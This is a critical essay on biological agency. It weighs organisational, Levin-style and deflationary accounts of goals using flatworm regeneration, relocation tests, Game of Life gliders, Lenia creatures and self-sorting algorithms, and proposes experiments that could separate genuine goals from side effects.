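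Barandiaran and colleagues respond differently, saying that a self-maintaining network need not consist of chemical reactions. It could also consist of patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices, each of which can have its own norms. This would explain how a person can pursue goals that harm the body. Smoking, for example, produces the craving that leads to more smoking. But if a habit has norms because it keeps itself going, we need to know whether smoking the next cigarette is the smoker's goal or the habit's. We would also have to decide whether fashions and rumours have goals, which brings back the inflationary objection.

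The organisational view also doesn't fully determine a system's goals. It explains why reaching food matters to *E. coli* and counts a wasted trip toward methyl-aspartate as a failure, but it doesn't settle whether the bacterium's goal is aspartate, energy or its own continued existence.

### Artefacts and borderline chemistry

Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly deny that an agent must be alive, and *A Matter of Time* allows that a synthetic system could qualify if it regenerated its own constraints and met the other conditions. Both positions count against the suspicion that these definitions simply describe living things and then declare that only those are agents. Chemistry may supply intermediate cases. *Acceleration of lipid reproduction by emergence of microscopic motion* describes fatty molecules that speed up their own production and also make oil droplets move. According to the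 title, this movement speeds up production further, so it may help to produce the molecules that cause it. Such a system is still far from closure, but Brancazio and Meyer's charge that any benefit is accidental is less clearly true of it.

The organisational accounts give conflicting results for existing machines, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low. If we measure viability by how long the robot keeps running, as Sowinski and colleagues do for their forager, its information about the charger is very valuable. If we measure viability by how orderly the robot's physical state remains, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert prefer, the information has little value, because a robot with a flat battery doesn't fall apart. The robot scores zero on the Semantic Closure Index because a factory made all of its sensors and circuits.

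It isn't obvious why making one's own parts should matter so much. A woman with a cochlear implant, a device that electrically stimulates the hearing nerve, responds to sounds through a factory-made interpreter. Her index is therefore slightly lower than if she heard without the implant, but she is no less of an agent. A defender can answer that the rest of her body still maintains itself, and that the index measures closure, not agency. But then we need to know how much closure an agent must have, and López-Díaz and Gershenson don't set a threshold.

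If the vacuum cleaner had a workshop in which it made and replaced all of its parts, it would be precarious in much the same way as a bacterium. On the organisational view, finding its charger could then become a goal of its own. Cleaning the floor would not become one, because the robot could keep itself going just as well in a dirty house.

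## Genes, cells and tissues: whether agency explains anything in biology

A definition of agency could separate bacteria from oil droplets and still be useless to people who study bacteria. Biologists already explain what organisms do by describing their mechanisms and the natural selection that shaped them, and deflationists say these explanations are enough. Defenders of agency think goals explain something more, but they disagree about which things have goals, with candidates ranging from whole animals to single cells.

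### Goals at every scale

Levin and Dennett (2020), in *Cognition all the way down*, observed that biologists talk freely about the functions of proteins and cells without thinking that this commits them to purposes. They urged biologists to catch up with engineers, who had been building goal-directed machines since the 1940s. The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, quotes their description of an agent, which needs only a structure that lets it use information to perform tasks, beginning with preserving itself. Under this description, an agent need not be conscious, understand anything or have a mind.

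Levin and Dennett compare agents by the scale of their goals. In a passage that Mind Matters (2020) reprinted, they say that a single cell's goals are roughly the size of the cell, while tissues, animals and anthills can pursue larger ones. They consider an agent's material and origin irrelevant. This conflicts with the self-maintenance theories, some of which treat a robot's factory-made parts as a reason against calling it an agent.

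Levin decides how much agency to ascribe to a system by asking which tools work on it. In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) treat a claim about a system's mind as a claim that certain tools, from cybernetics to psychoanalysis, will work on it. The right tools are the ones that give the most prediction, control and new discoveries. For example, we can manage a thermostat by understanding its feedback, but it is easier to get a dog to sit by rewarding it than by rewiring its nerves. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that these judgments are relative to an observer, as Dennett's were. Deflationists can welcome that concession, but it doesn't mean that observers can choose whether a tool works.

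Levin's best evidence comes from planarians, flatworms that can regrow missing parts. When researchers cut off both ends of a planarian, the middle piece reliably grows one head and one tail. The researchers exposed other worms to a chemical that changed the pattern of voltages across their bodies. These worms still had one head and looked normal, but when the researchers cut them, the pieces grew a head at each end, and did so again in later rounds of cutting.

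Chis-Ciure and Levin conclude that the voltage pattern represents how many heads the worm should have if it is injured, not how many it has now. This looks like the kind of internal state that Okasha asked for, one that represents a goal and helps to bring it about. A deflationist can compare the pattern to the setting on a thermostat's dial. Turning the dial up in July has no effect until the weather gets cold, when the new setting determines how warm the house will be. The pattern does differ from the dial's setting, because the worm's own cells hold it, but a stored setting is not enough to make something an agent.

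### Measuring a search

Chis-Ciure and Levin also propose a way to measure how well a system pursues a goal. They describe its task as a search through possible states, and compare the cost of its search with the cost of a blind one that chooses at random among the same possible moves:

K = log₁₀ (cost of blind search / cost of the system's search).

A system that does no better than chance scores 0, and each additional point means that its search is ten times cheaper.

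Their first example is *Dictyostelium*, a soil amoeba that crawls toward a chemical called cyclic AMP. From measurements of how far these amoebae wander, they estimate that one moving at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. They say one following the chemical takes about 100 seconds, which makes K about 2.2 to 2.3. This seems too fast, since *Dictyostelium* usually crawls at about 10 micrometres a minute, which would make K about 1.5.

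A bigger problem is that a sinking bead can score as well as the amoeba. A silica bead one micrometre wide, about twice as dense as water, takes about 180 seconds to sink through 100 micrometres of water. It would take about 23,000 seconds to travel that far if only the random jostling of water molecules moved it, according to the formula that Chis-Ciure and Levin use for the amoeba. The bead therefore has a K of about 2.1, and a bead twice as wide would score about 3.

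They could reply that the blind search must be subject to the same constraints as the real one. Gravity pulls on the bead whatever it does, so a "blind" bead would sink too, and K would be 0. This is reasonable, but it requires counting gravity as part of the bead's circumstances and the response to cyclic AMP as part of the amoeba. We need an account of what belongs to a system before we can calculate its K.

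In their second example, researchers kept planarians in water containing barium chloride, which made most of the worms' heads disintegrate within three days. By day 37, the worms had grown new heads that tolerated barium, and the activity of about 2,700 genes had changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right change in just ten of these genes, and there are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, they would need about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds to try them all. The worms took about 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so K is about 21.

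Nearly all of this score comes from assuming that the ten changes help only when they occur together. Suppose instead that each change helps a little by itself, and that the cells keep any change that helps. If each of the 100,000 cells tries one gene, one round tests all 2,700 many times over. Finding ten useful changes in ten rounds would take 12.5 days, less time than the worms took. This procedure isn't blind in Chis-Ciure and Levin's sense, because it keeps what works, but it needs no foresight and no representation of a finished head. The worms also may not have searched at all, since barium may have triggered an old response to some other kind of stress.

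Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that K is only as good as the blind search chosen for comparison, and they think its merit is that researchers who use it have to state such assumptions. They also anticipate the complaint that organisms obviously do better than chance, and reply that K makes this measurable and open to refutation. But a high K shows only that a system reaches an end state efficiently, not that the end state is the system's own goal.

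*Mind Everywhere*, another defence of this approach, makes a narrower claim. It accepts that we may best explain homeostasis, the keeping of conditions such as temperature within limits, without mentioning agency, and that natural selection alone may explain many adaptations. But it argues that these explanations cannot adequately account for certain experiments on unconventional minds, or suggest how to extend those experiments. Experiments can test this claim, but the results so far are mixed. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss a review by Loy and colleagues, who found that experiments on associative learning in single-celled organisms had clear limitations and that other researchers could not always replicate them.

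### Self-regulation without a mind

In 2022, Sultan, the biologist Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh gave a more restrained definition, which Quanta Magazine quotes. They define biological agency as a living system's capacity to participate in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating its structures and activities in response to the conditions it encounters. A plant that grows broader leaves in the shade would be an example. They say this agency implies neither intention nor consciousness, and that it fills gaps in gene-centred explanations of how traits develop, how organisms inherit them and how new ones arise.

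*Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne's critique, objects to the word "participate". A patient can participate in her own treatment because the treatment is separate from her and she has some choice about it. But an organism's development is the organism going through the stages of its life, so it is hard to see how the organism could fail to participate. Sultan and colleagues could drop the word and keep "regulating", which describes something biologists can observe. Okasha told Quanta Magazine he worries that agency would then often be only a fancy synonym for plasticity, the long-familiar ability of organisms to respond differently to different conditions.

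Other biologists claim much more. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) contrast a trout swimming against the current with the water, which flows downhill. They argue that all life has agency, that agency can come only from an intact organism, and that it is distinct from causal explanation. They deny that this is vitalism, the old idea that a special force animates living things. But if agency is separate from causes, it is hard to see how an experiment could detect it.

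### Selection, minds and what is left over

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that goal-directedness in organisms is always one of two things. Usually it is adaptation, which natural selection explains. Bacteria, for example, move toward food because their ancestors that did so left more descendants. In humans, and perhaps in a few other animals with complex nervous systems, it can also be the pursuit of a goal that the animal represents to itself, such as winning a game. Psychology explains this second kind. On their view, there is no third kind, common to yeast, ferns and mammals, that the word "agency" could refer to.

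They don't think self-destructive behaviour is an exception. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because they mistake them for water. They do this because it worked for their ancestors, which had no cars around them. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season, while males kept away from females live longer. Biologists have to count offspring to find out whether the frenzy is adaptive, rather than ask whether it is good for the male. The same explanation covers the salmon and honeybees that are a problem for self-maintenance theories.

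Ball replies that selection gives organisms goals but doesn't explain how those goals work. Nobody would explain vision by natural selection without mentioning optics or nerves. Hunger is adaptive too, but we can't infer from this how the brain registers hunger or what a hungry animal will do. A hungry fox may chase a hare or stay with its cubs, and we can find an evolutionary reason for either choice, so Ball concludes that adaptation as such predicts nothing.

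That conclusion is too strong. If insects evolved to recognise water by the light it reflects, we should expect them to lay eggs on other surfaces that reflect light the same way. Ball is right that we also need to know how a behaviour works, but DiFrisco and Gawne agree, and they leave that question to the study of mechanisms.

They also doubt that anyone can identify the goals of an organism that can't report its thoughts, except by reference to natural selection. If we say a stem cell's goal is to become a particular type of cell, but it fails and dies, we could equally say its goal was to die. A goal can explain something only if we can detect it without looking at what the system ends up doing.

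Ball calls this a good point, but answers that biologists already recognise goals when they study error correction. A cell detects and removes many of the mistakes it makes when copying its DNA, and Ball argues that there can be mistakes only if there is a goal. Biologists can therefore look for machinery that detects and reverses departures from an outcome, as well as for the outcome itself. But such machinery is a form of negative feedback, which thermostats also have.

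Another of Ball's examples is a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. He says it pursues a bacterium just as a fox pursues a hare, though with much simpler feedback between sensing and movement. But phages can't swim. They drift until they bump into a suitable bacterium and attach to it, so the pursuit is an illusion of the kind deflationists warn about. A white blood cell would have been a better example.

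### A rival explanation or something to explain

According to DiFrisco and Gawne, defenders of agency often think that mechanisms can't explain how a whole organism influences its parts. But biologists already explain such influences mechanistically. In a nerve cell, proteins called ion channels control the voltage across the membrane, and the voltage in turn opens and closes the channels. The state of the whole cell affects its parts, but we would learn nothing by saying that the voltage has agency.

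DiFrisco and Gawne treat apparent choices in the same way. When glucose runs low and lactose is available, *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose. They describe this as multistability, which means having more than one attractor, rather than as a decision. A layer of liquid heated from below can also switch between patterns of flow. If switching makes the bacterium an agent, they see no way to avoid calling the liquid one too. They use this inflationary objection to support a deflationary conclusion.

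A defender can answer that the bacterium, unlike the liquid, makes and repairs the parts that do the switching. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that cells maintain themselves, but reply that biologists can explain this without mentioning agency, so self-maintenance theories don't need the concept.

Ball thinks that this line of argument makes a category error, because it treats agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation rather than as something for mechanisms to explain. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing electrons along, and ice melts because the movement of its molecules overcomes the bonds between them, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis and melting are unreal. Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had also misunderstood her proposal, since she regards agency as the physical outcome of natural processes.

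This reply rebuts the claim that agency must be something mysterious, but it doesn't show that agency is as good a concept as photosynthesis. Botanists agree on how to test whether a plant photosynthesises, and they can explain how a cactus and an oak do it by largely the same mechanism. Biologists have no agreed test for agency, and it is an open question whether a bacterium and a fox pursue food by mechanisms with anything important in common. Kevin Mitchell and his colleague Henry Potter want a theory that would explain how organisms set their goals and combine information to make decisions, and that would provide ways to measure different dimensions of agency. Ball acknowledges in his Quanta Magazine essay that no such theory exists yet.

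The essay does suggest a case where biologists may already rely on agency. When animals start eating a new plant, natural selection may begin to favour traits that help them digest it, so the behaviour changes before the genes do. This can be tested, and it counts against the idea that genetic change always comes first. But a critic can describe the same sequence as flexible behaviour followed by selection, without saying that the animals set their own goals.

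### Slightly cognitive, slightly able to fly

Some defenders of agency say that bacteria are slightly cognitive, since human minds evolved gradually from simpler beginnings. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that birds evolved gradually from wingless dinosaurs, but it would be absurd to say that those dinosaurs could fly a little, and saying so wouldn't explain how flight evolved. In the same way, calling bacteria slightly cognitive describes an ancestor in terms of something that only its descendants had.

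Ball accepts that some traits don't extend backwards like this. For example, it would not help to call the first single-celled organisms multicellular "in groups of 1". But he argues that agency is like these traits only if we define it as requiring conscious deliberation, which is the point in dispute.

The comparison with flight is therefore less decisive than it looks. Vision also evolved gradually, and it is not absurd to say that an animal with a simple patch of light-sensitive cells can see a little, because the patch already does part of what an eye does. Whether agency is more like flight or vision depends on whether simple organisms already do part of what human agents do. It is plausible that they regulate themselves in response to food, but not that they form intentions, which is why it matters that Levin calls simple systems cognitive and Sultan doesn't.

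### The relocation test

Bourrat and Barron separate the question of whether a thing is a candidate for having goals from the question of whether it is useful to describe it in terms of goals. These disputes tend to mix the two.

To answer the first question, they imagine moving an entity to a random place in its normal biological environment. If it can maintain itself and reproduce there, it is a candidate. If it can do so only in a particular position within something larger, any goal probably belongs to the larger thing.

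| Entity | New location | What would happen | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human gene | Elsewhere in the nucleus | The cell generally couldn't copy it, because it lacks a site where copying can start | No |
| Human chromosome | Elsewhere in the nucleus, or outside it | The cell could copy it inside the nucleus but not outside | Only within the nucleus, and in a limited sense |
| Retrotransposon that codes for its own copying enzymes | Elsewhere in the cell | It could persist and make more copies | Yes |
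| Retrotransposon that lacks these enzymes | Elsewhere in the cell | It could multiply only if other retrotransposons supplied the enzymes | Depends on what else is in the cell |
| Cell | Elsewhere in the body | Many types would survive for a time and some would divide, but a long motor neuron would soon die | Often |
| Tissue | Elsewhere in the body | It would usually die without a good connection to the blood supply | Rarely |
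| Honeybee colony | Elsewhere in its usual surroundings | It would continue to grow and reproduce | Yes |

Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves from one place in the genome to another. They show that the test doesn't simply favour larger things. A retrotransposon with the right enzymes passes, while most organs fail, even though a heart is far more complex and does far more for the animal.

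Unlike Levin's scale of goals, the test gives a reason to exclude some biological entities, based on what they can do. Bourrat and Barron claim only a weak kind of teleology for the candidates. They think physics and chemistry could, in principle, fully explain what any candidate does.

### Problems with relocation

The result depends on which environment we choose, as the chromosome shows. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice is partly arbitrary. They consider organoids, small organ-like structures grown from stem cells. An organoid placed at random in a laboratory would die, so they say it isn't a candidate. But if its environment is the warm, nutrient-filled dish in which it grows, it might survive anywhere in it. They compare the difficulty to an unsolved problem about probability, in which a person's chance of dying this year depends on whether we group her with other women, smokers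 or mountaineers.

Some organisms also seem to fail the requirement that an entity survive without a particular arrangement. An oak uprooted and dropped elsewhere in its own forest will die unless replanted, much as a skin graft dies without a blood supply. If we count standing upright with its roots in soil as part of an oak's normal environment, a defender of tissues could count a connection to blood vessels as part of a tissue's normal environment.

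The most common kind of white blood cell raises a different problem because it chases bacteria but can't divide once it is mature. It fails Bourrat and Barron's test for agency if a candidate must be able to reproduce, but passes during its short life if a candidate only has to maintain itself. They state the test both ways, and sometimes add that reproduction counts only "where applicable".

Bourrat and Barron consider only survival and reproduction, which leaves out most of what people want to explain by agency, such as why a hare runs for one hedge and not another. The restriction to biology also matters, because without it a forest fire would be a candidate for having goals. A burning twig dropped almost anywhere in a dry forest will keep burning and start new fires.

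### When it helps to talk about goals

On the second question, Bourrat and Barron compare two kinds of explanation. An *algorithmic* explanation describes a process step by step without mentioning purposes, while a *teleonomic* explanation says what something is for. A complete algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book on fluids, muscles and nerves, but "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all we need.

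The short version can also suggest what to investigate. A biologist who supposes that a structure is for something can work out what other features it should have and look for them. But it can mislead. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve the queen, and this hid how much the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, talk about animals acting for the good of their species drew attention away from competition between individuals.

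Describing the heart by its purpose is useful even though the heart fails the relocation test. The same is true of genes, which biologists often describe as trying to spread copies of themselves. So the usefulness of goal talk doesn't show that a system has goals. This is a problem for anyone who cites Levin's practical successes as evidence that agency is really present in cells and tissues. It is less of a problem for Levin, who accepts that whether a system counts as an agent is relative to an observer, but on that view his successes don't refute the deflationist.

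### What a goal would have to predict

DiFrisco and Gawne challenge defenders of agency to show what the concept can do for biological research that existing explanations can't do better. To do this, a defender needs a prediction that follows from a system's goal but not from its known mechanism. The prediction should concern circumstances the system's ancestors didn't face, because otherwise natural selection may lead us to expect the same result.

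The worms' tolerance of barium depends on an ion channel called TRPM, and they lose it when researchers block the channel. Suppose researchers blocked TRPM from the beginning. If the worms have one built-in response to barium that works through this channel, they should never regrow tolerant heads. If their cells are searching for any way to build a working head, some should eventually find another. Chis-Ciure and Levin should expect the second result, since they adopt William James's definition of intelligence as "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it".

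One success wouldn't settle the matter, because the worms might have two built-in responses. The researchers would have to block several routes, preferably with drugs unlike anything planarians encounter in nature. If the worms kept finding new routes to the same result, DiFrisco and Gawne could still say that natural selection had produced a very flexible mechanism, and they would probably be right. But the researchers would have predicted the outcome from the goal when nobody could have predicted it from the mechanism. If the worms never recovered, the idea that they search for a solution would have led to a false prediction.

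Researchers could also test whether the voltage pattern stores a target for the whole body. If it does, changing it once should change how the worm recovers from many kinds of injury, including kinds nobody has tried. If each kind of injury needed a different voltage change, the pattern would be more like a set of separate switches than a goal.

DiFrisco and Gawne think that describing organisms as agents is useful to an experimenter only when nothing is known about how the organisms work. On that view, even a successful prediction made by attributing a goal to flatworms would reflect our ignorance, and a complete account of the mechanism would make the goal unnecessary. Nobody has such an account of a flatworm, so experiments on flatworms can't yet show whether DiFrisco and Gawne are right.

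## Gliders, Lenia creatures and sorting programs: agency in fully known rules

Each side in the dispute about flatworms can hope that undiscovered details will support it. Neither side can hope for this in a simulation whose author wrote every rule. If people who know all the rules still disagree about whether something in the simulation has a goal, they disagree about what a goal is.

The best-known simulation of this kind is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each with eight neighbours, that are either on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on only if exactly three are. Although these rules contain nothing about gliders or movement, a pattern of five "on" cells called a glider reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

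### Everything that can touch a glider

Randall Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, worked out how a glider responds to anything that can touch it. He counts the empty cells bordering the five "on" cells as part of the glider, because the pattern needs them to be off. Another 24 cells lie just outside this border, and they can be on or off in 2²⁴ (16,777,216) combinations. Beer tried every combination on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the wedge and the rocket.

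Nearly all combinations of the 24 cells' states destroy the glider. The wedge survives 72,440 of them (0.43%) and the rocket 22,496 (0.13%). Beer sorts the combinations that a glider survives into six classes by their effect on it. Some have no effect, and others change its shape, orientation or direction of travel. A surviving wedge reverses direction if one particular cell among the 24 is on, and otherwise keeps its direction. From the sizes of Beer's classes, the wedge reverses in 43,008 of the 72,440 cases, or 59%.

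Most gliders that meet an obstacle disintegrate, but an onlooker who saw only the survivors might conclude that gliders avoid obstacles. Many of the survivors don't last either. When Beer set up the surroundings once and then let them change by the rules, the wedge survived a second step in only 4,458 of the 72,440 cases, and more than ten steps in 2,241.

Beer calls the set of survivable contacts the glider's "cognitive domain", a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that a living system knows its surroundings by changing in response to them without falling apart. Beer concedes that this use of "cognitive" is controversial. Biehl later generalised the idea into a formal definition of perception. One argument for the idea is that the six classes exist only because there is a glider for the surroundings to affect, and aren't in the rules of the grid. A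 deflationist can answer that a lock also divides keys into those that turn it and those that don't, but nobody thinks a lock perceives keys.

Unlike a lock, a glider continually remakes itself. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) describes a glider as a network of 352 local processes linked by 5,912 dependencies, and derives the limits of its survival from this network. Nobody has to stipulate when the glider dies, whereas a programmer has to choose the fuel level at which a simulated animal dies. But whether a glider is about to die depends partly on cells too far away to affect it yet, so it can't respond to how close it is to dying. Beer and colleagues also acknowledge that the limits depend partly on the observer. They count a glider as dead if its organisation breaks down at all, but another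 observer could count it as alive if it re-formed immediately.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, objects that survival is too crude a standard, because an agent should be able to do better or worse and regulate itself accordingly. Beer replies that the contacts a glider survives leave it with different prospects. For example, a wedge can survive more than three times as many surroundings as a rocket. Some outcomes are therefore better than others for the glider, but it does nothing to bring the better ones about.

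### Creatures that turn away from hidden regions

Lenia, which Bert Chan introduced in 2019, is a smoother relative of the Game of Life. Each cell has a value A between 0 and 1. At every step, the program takes a weighted average U of the values around the cell, out to a fixed distance, and computes

new A = A + Δt × G(U),

cutting off any result below 0 or above 1. Here Δt is the size of the step and G is a growth function. Typically, a cell's value rises if its surroundings are moderately full and falls if they are emptier or fuller. Some choices of G allow rounded patterns to glide across the grid and regain their shape after small disturbances. Lenia researchers call these patterns creatures.

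Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested what creatures do near regions that give them no information. They hid parts of the grid and computed U from the visible cells alone:

U = weighted sum of the visible values / total weight of the visible cells.

Cool and colleagues placed four kinds of creature in ten environments with different arrangements of hidden regions, and started each one from the centre in 360 directions. This gave 14,400 runs of 2,000 steps each. Three of the four creatures tended to turn away from hidden regions, although nobody had designed them to do so. The researchers named this behaviour agnosiophobia, or fear of the unknown.

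To find out why the creatures differed, they also placed a small hidden patch at each point of each creature's body.

| Creature | What it does at a hidden region | Where a small hidden patch kills it |
|---|---|---|
| O2u | Starts turning away before its body reaches the region | A thin strip at the centre of its front edge, widening into its core |
| K4s | Follows the edge, or changes shape and comes out in the opposite direction | A few places behind the zones that make it turn |
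| K6s | Often travels along the edge | Nowhere, though some patches make it grow without limit or change into something else |
| S1s | Dies | Most of its front |

A patch on one side of a creature generally made it turn toward the other side. The places where a patch caused the largest turns were next to those where it was fatal.

### Free to recover facing another way

Cool and colleagues explain the turning by the shape of the creatures' basins of attraction. A creature keeps its shape wherever it is and whichever way it faces, so its attractor is a family of states. They call its heading a free variable because it can change while the creature stays within this family. After a disturbance, the creature returns to its old shape, but its heading may be different.

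Creatures made large turns only when they were badly distorted and took a long time to recover, though many such recoveries produced little turning. Cool and colleagues infer that a creature makes a large turn only when a disturbance brings it close to the edge of its basin, where a slightly larger disturbance would destroy it. They couldn't map that edge directly because there are too many possible states.

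On this account, a creature needs a free heading and a body in which disturbances change that heading before they kill the creature. S1s has a free heading, but its front is so fragile that it usually dies before it can turn. K6s is so robust that hidden regions rarely disturb it enough to make it turn sharply.

The name "fear of the unknown" is questionable because of how the experiment hides information. Suppose 60% of the weight around a cell falls on visible cells, which contribute 0.12 to the average. Dividing by 0.6 gives U = 0.2, as if the hidden cells also had an average value of 0.2. If the hidden region is empty, the true figure is 0.12. The creature is then reacting to a false reading that makes the region ahead seem as full as the visible surroundings. If Cool and colleagues had counted hidden cells as empty, a creature approaching through empty space would have moved as usual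 until its own body began to enter the region. They avoided this because the zeros would also have been false information, but any way of filling the gap assumes something about the hidden cells.

A deflationist can say that the geometry explains the avoidance without any goal. If a two-wheeled cart runs its right wheel into mud, the wheel slows and the cart turns right, further into the mud. Nobody thinks the cart wants to be in the mud. A Lenia creature disturbed on its right turns left, which happens to be useful. Cool and colleagues say that each creature's turning direction is a fixed property that "could have been otherwise".

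Someone who thinks a minimal goal consists in this geometry can accept the whole explanation. A white blood cell's steering is also a chain of causes, and explaining it doesn't show that the cell has no goal. The creature reliably returns to its own shape, and it can do so by changing its heading in places where going straight would kill it. Cool and colleagues suggest that its goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern. They reject Heylighen's requirement of an energy flow because Lenia has no energy. They would rank balls in bowls and Lenia creatures on a single scale by the complexity of their attractors.

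That scale has to rank systems by more than free variables, because a ball in a long, level gutter has one too. After a diagonal push, the ball returns to the gutter's lowest line, but at a different point along it. If a block slides along the gutter toward the ball, the ball moves away. The Lenia creature also rebuilds its own pattern at every step and can begin to turn before its body reaches the hidden region, but these are differences in self-maintenance and sensing, not in the attractor.

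### Searching for creatures that survive obstacles

Cool and colleagues chose creatures from Chan's catalogue that were stable and moved, and did not choose them for avoiding anything. Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, instead searched for rules that produce creatures able to get past obstacles. In their version of Lenia, an obstacle destroys any part of a creature that enters it, and the creature can detect the obstacle only through this damage to its shape.

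Their search works as follows.

1. It picks a target position, usually a little further away than any creature has reached.
2. It takes the stored rules and starting pattern that came closest to that position.
3. It adjusts the numbers in both so that, after 50 steps, the pattern ends up nearer the target. Later targets lie among randomly placed obstacles.
4. It tests the result on new arrangements of obstacles and stores it for later use.

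In about 117,000 simulation runs, the search found 486 moving creatures, of which 261 (54%) survived more than 95% of the obstacle tests. Trying 117,000 sets of rules at random found only 30 moving creatures, of which 20 (67%) met the same standard. The proportion was higher among the random finds, although the 486 included creatures from early in the search, before it reached the obstacles. When the researchers ran the search without obstacles, robustness did not improve in the same way, so training among obstacles helped.

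Hamon and colleagues define a sensorimotor agent as a moving creature that passes this 95% test. To survive a test, a creature only has to be a single coherent pattern after 2,000 steps, so a tough creature that never steered could pass. The researchers do report that their creatures change direction at obstacles, and that one turned when they cut away part of its body. The best creatures also survived many conditions absent from their training, including changes of scale and cells that updated at different times, but fast-moving obstacles often killed them. The researchers acknowledge that several of their analyses are subjective.

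The search gives these creatures a history that the catalogue creatures lack. The search would probably have kept different rules if obstacles had been harmless. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the creature is therefore an agent only together with the search, just as the thermostat was an agent only together with its designers. But the search was set up to find creatures that reach a particular position after 50 steps, and the finished creatures just keep travelling. If they have a goal, such as staying in one piece, they didn't simply inherit it from the search.

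### Numbers that sort themselves

Levin's search for problem-solving in unlikely places also includes ordinary computer programs. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, studied three standard methods of sorting a list. Normally one program controls the whole list, but they also made versions in which each number follows its own rule.

- **Bubble sort:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
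- **Insertion sort:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller and everything to its left is already in order.
- **Selection sort:** a number tries to swap directly into a target position, which starts at the far left and shifts right whenever a smaller number already occupies it.

They then "froze" some numbers so that these either could not start a swap or could not move at all. The self-sorting versions ended with fewer errors than the traditional ones. When other numbers could still move the frozen ones, self-sorting bubble sort averaged 0 errors with one frozen number and 2.64 with three.

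Their more striking claim is that the programs show delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal in order to get closer later. They score a list by its "sortedness", the percentage of numbers larger than the one before, with the first number always counting. When sortedness falls and then rises, they calculate

D = (rise − fall) / fall.

A program that moved at random would also go backwards sometimes, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether D increased when there were more frozen numbers to get around. These are their averages over 100 runs of the self-sorting versions.

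| Frozen numbers | D for bubble sort | D for insertion sort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.19 |

D also rose in the traditional versions of bubble and insertion sort, while selection sort showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bubble and insertion sort backtrack in response to obstacles. They find this remarkable because the rules are deterministic and contain no step for dealing with a frozen number or checking whether a move has helped.

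But D is above zero even when nothing is frozen, and the list 2, 4, 1, 3 shows why. Bubble sort and insertion sort can both sort it with the same three swaps.

| List | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 1, 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 0 |

Sortedness falls by 25 points and then rises by 50, so D is 1. But the number of pairs in the wrong order, including pairs that aren't adjacent, falls at every step. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order always lowers this number, because it corrects that pair and doesn't affect the order of any other. By this measure, neither method ever moves away from its goal, with or without frozen numbers.

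A defender could reply that every detour depends on how one measures distance. Someone walking around a wall gets further from the other side in straight-line distance, but closer along the route. That is true, but the walker has to find the route. A sorting program is more like a river, which sometimes bends away from the sea although it always flows downhill. A river may also bend more where there are more rocks, so the increase in D doesn't show that the program is solving a problem.

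Zhang and colleagues also mixed numbers that followed different methods. At the start, about 50% of neighbours followed the same method. In a mixture of bubble and selection sort, this rose to 72% partway through before returning to 50%. In control runs, where the two labels stood for the same method, the highest value was 65%. No number can detect which method another is using, but Zhang and colleagues say that numbers using the same method act as though they had a strong affinity for each other. They also consider a simpler explanation, which their data support. Selection sort moves numbers into place in fewer swaps, and this difference in speed could group numbers by method without any affinity between them.

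In the forum post *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, vladiim draws on a podcast by Brett Hall to object that giving each number its own rule changes what is being studied. This is a fair point about the clustering, which requires numbers with different rules, but it doesn't explain away the delayed gratification, which the traditional programs also showed.

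### Separating a competence from a side effect

If turning away is a competence of Lenia creatures, it should help them survive. An experimenter could test this by waiting until a creature has turned and recovered its shape, then rotating it back to its old heading. The rules treat all directions alike, so the rotation should do almost no harm. As a control, the experimenter could rotate other creatures by the same angle to a heading that is no more dangerous. If the creatures rotated back toward the hidden region die sooner than the others, the turn was useful, but if they live just as long, it was only a side effect of recovering.

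A useful turn could still be an accident. All four of Cool and colleagues' creatures tended to turn away from a patch on one side, but if turning toward it were equally likely, all four would turn away by chance one time in 16. Testing hundreds of creatures would show whether the tendency is general. Better still, Hamon and colleagues' method could be used to compare creatures from searches with obstacles to creatures from searches without them. If both kinds turn away equally often, the turning probably comes from the way such patterns recover. If those from searches with obstacles turn away much more often, the search has selected for turning away because of its effects.

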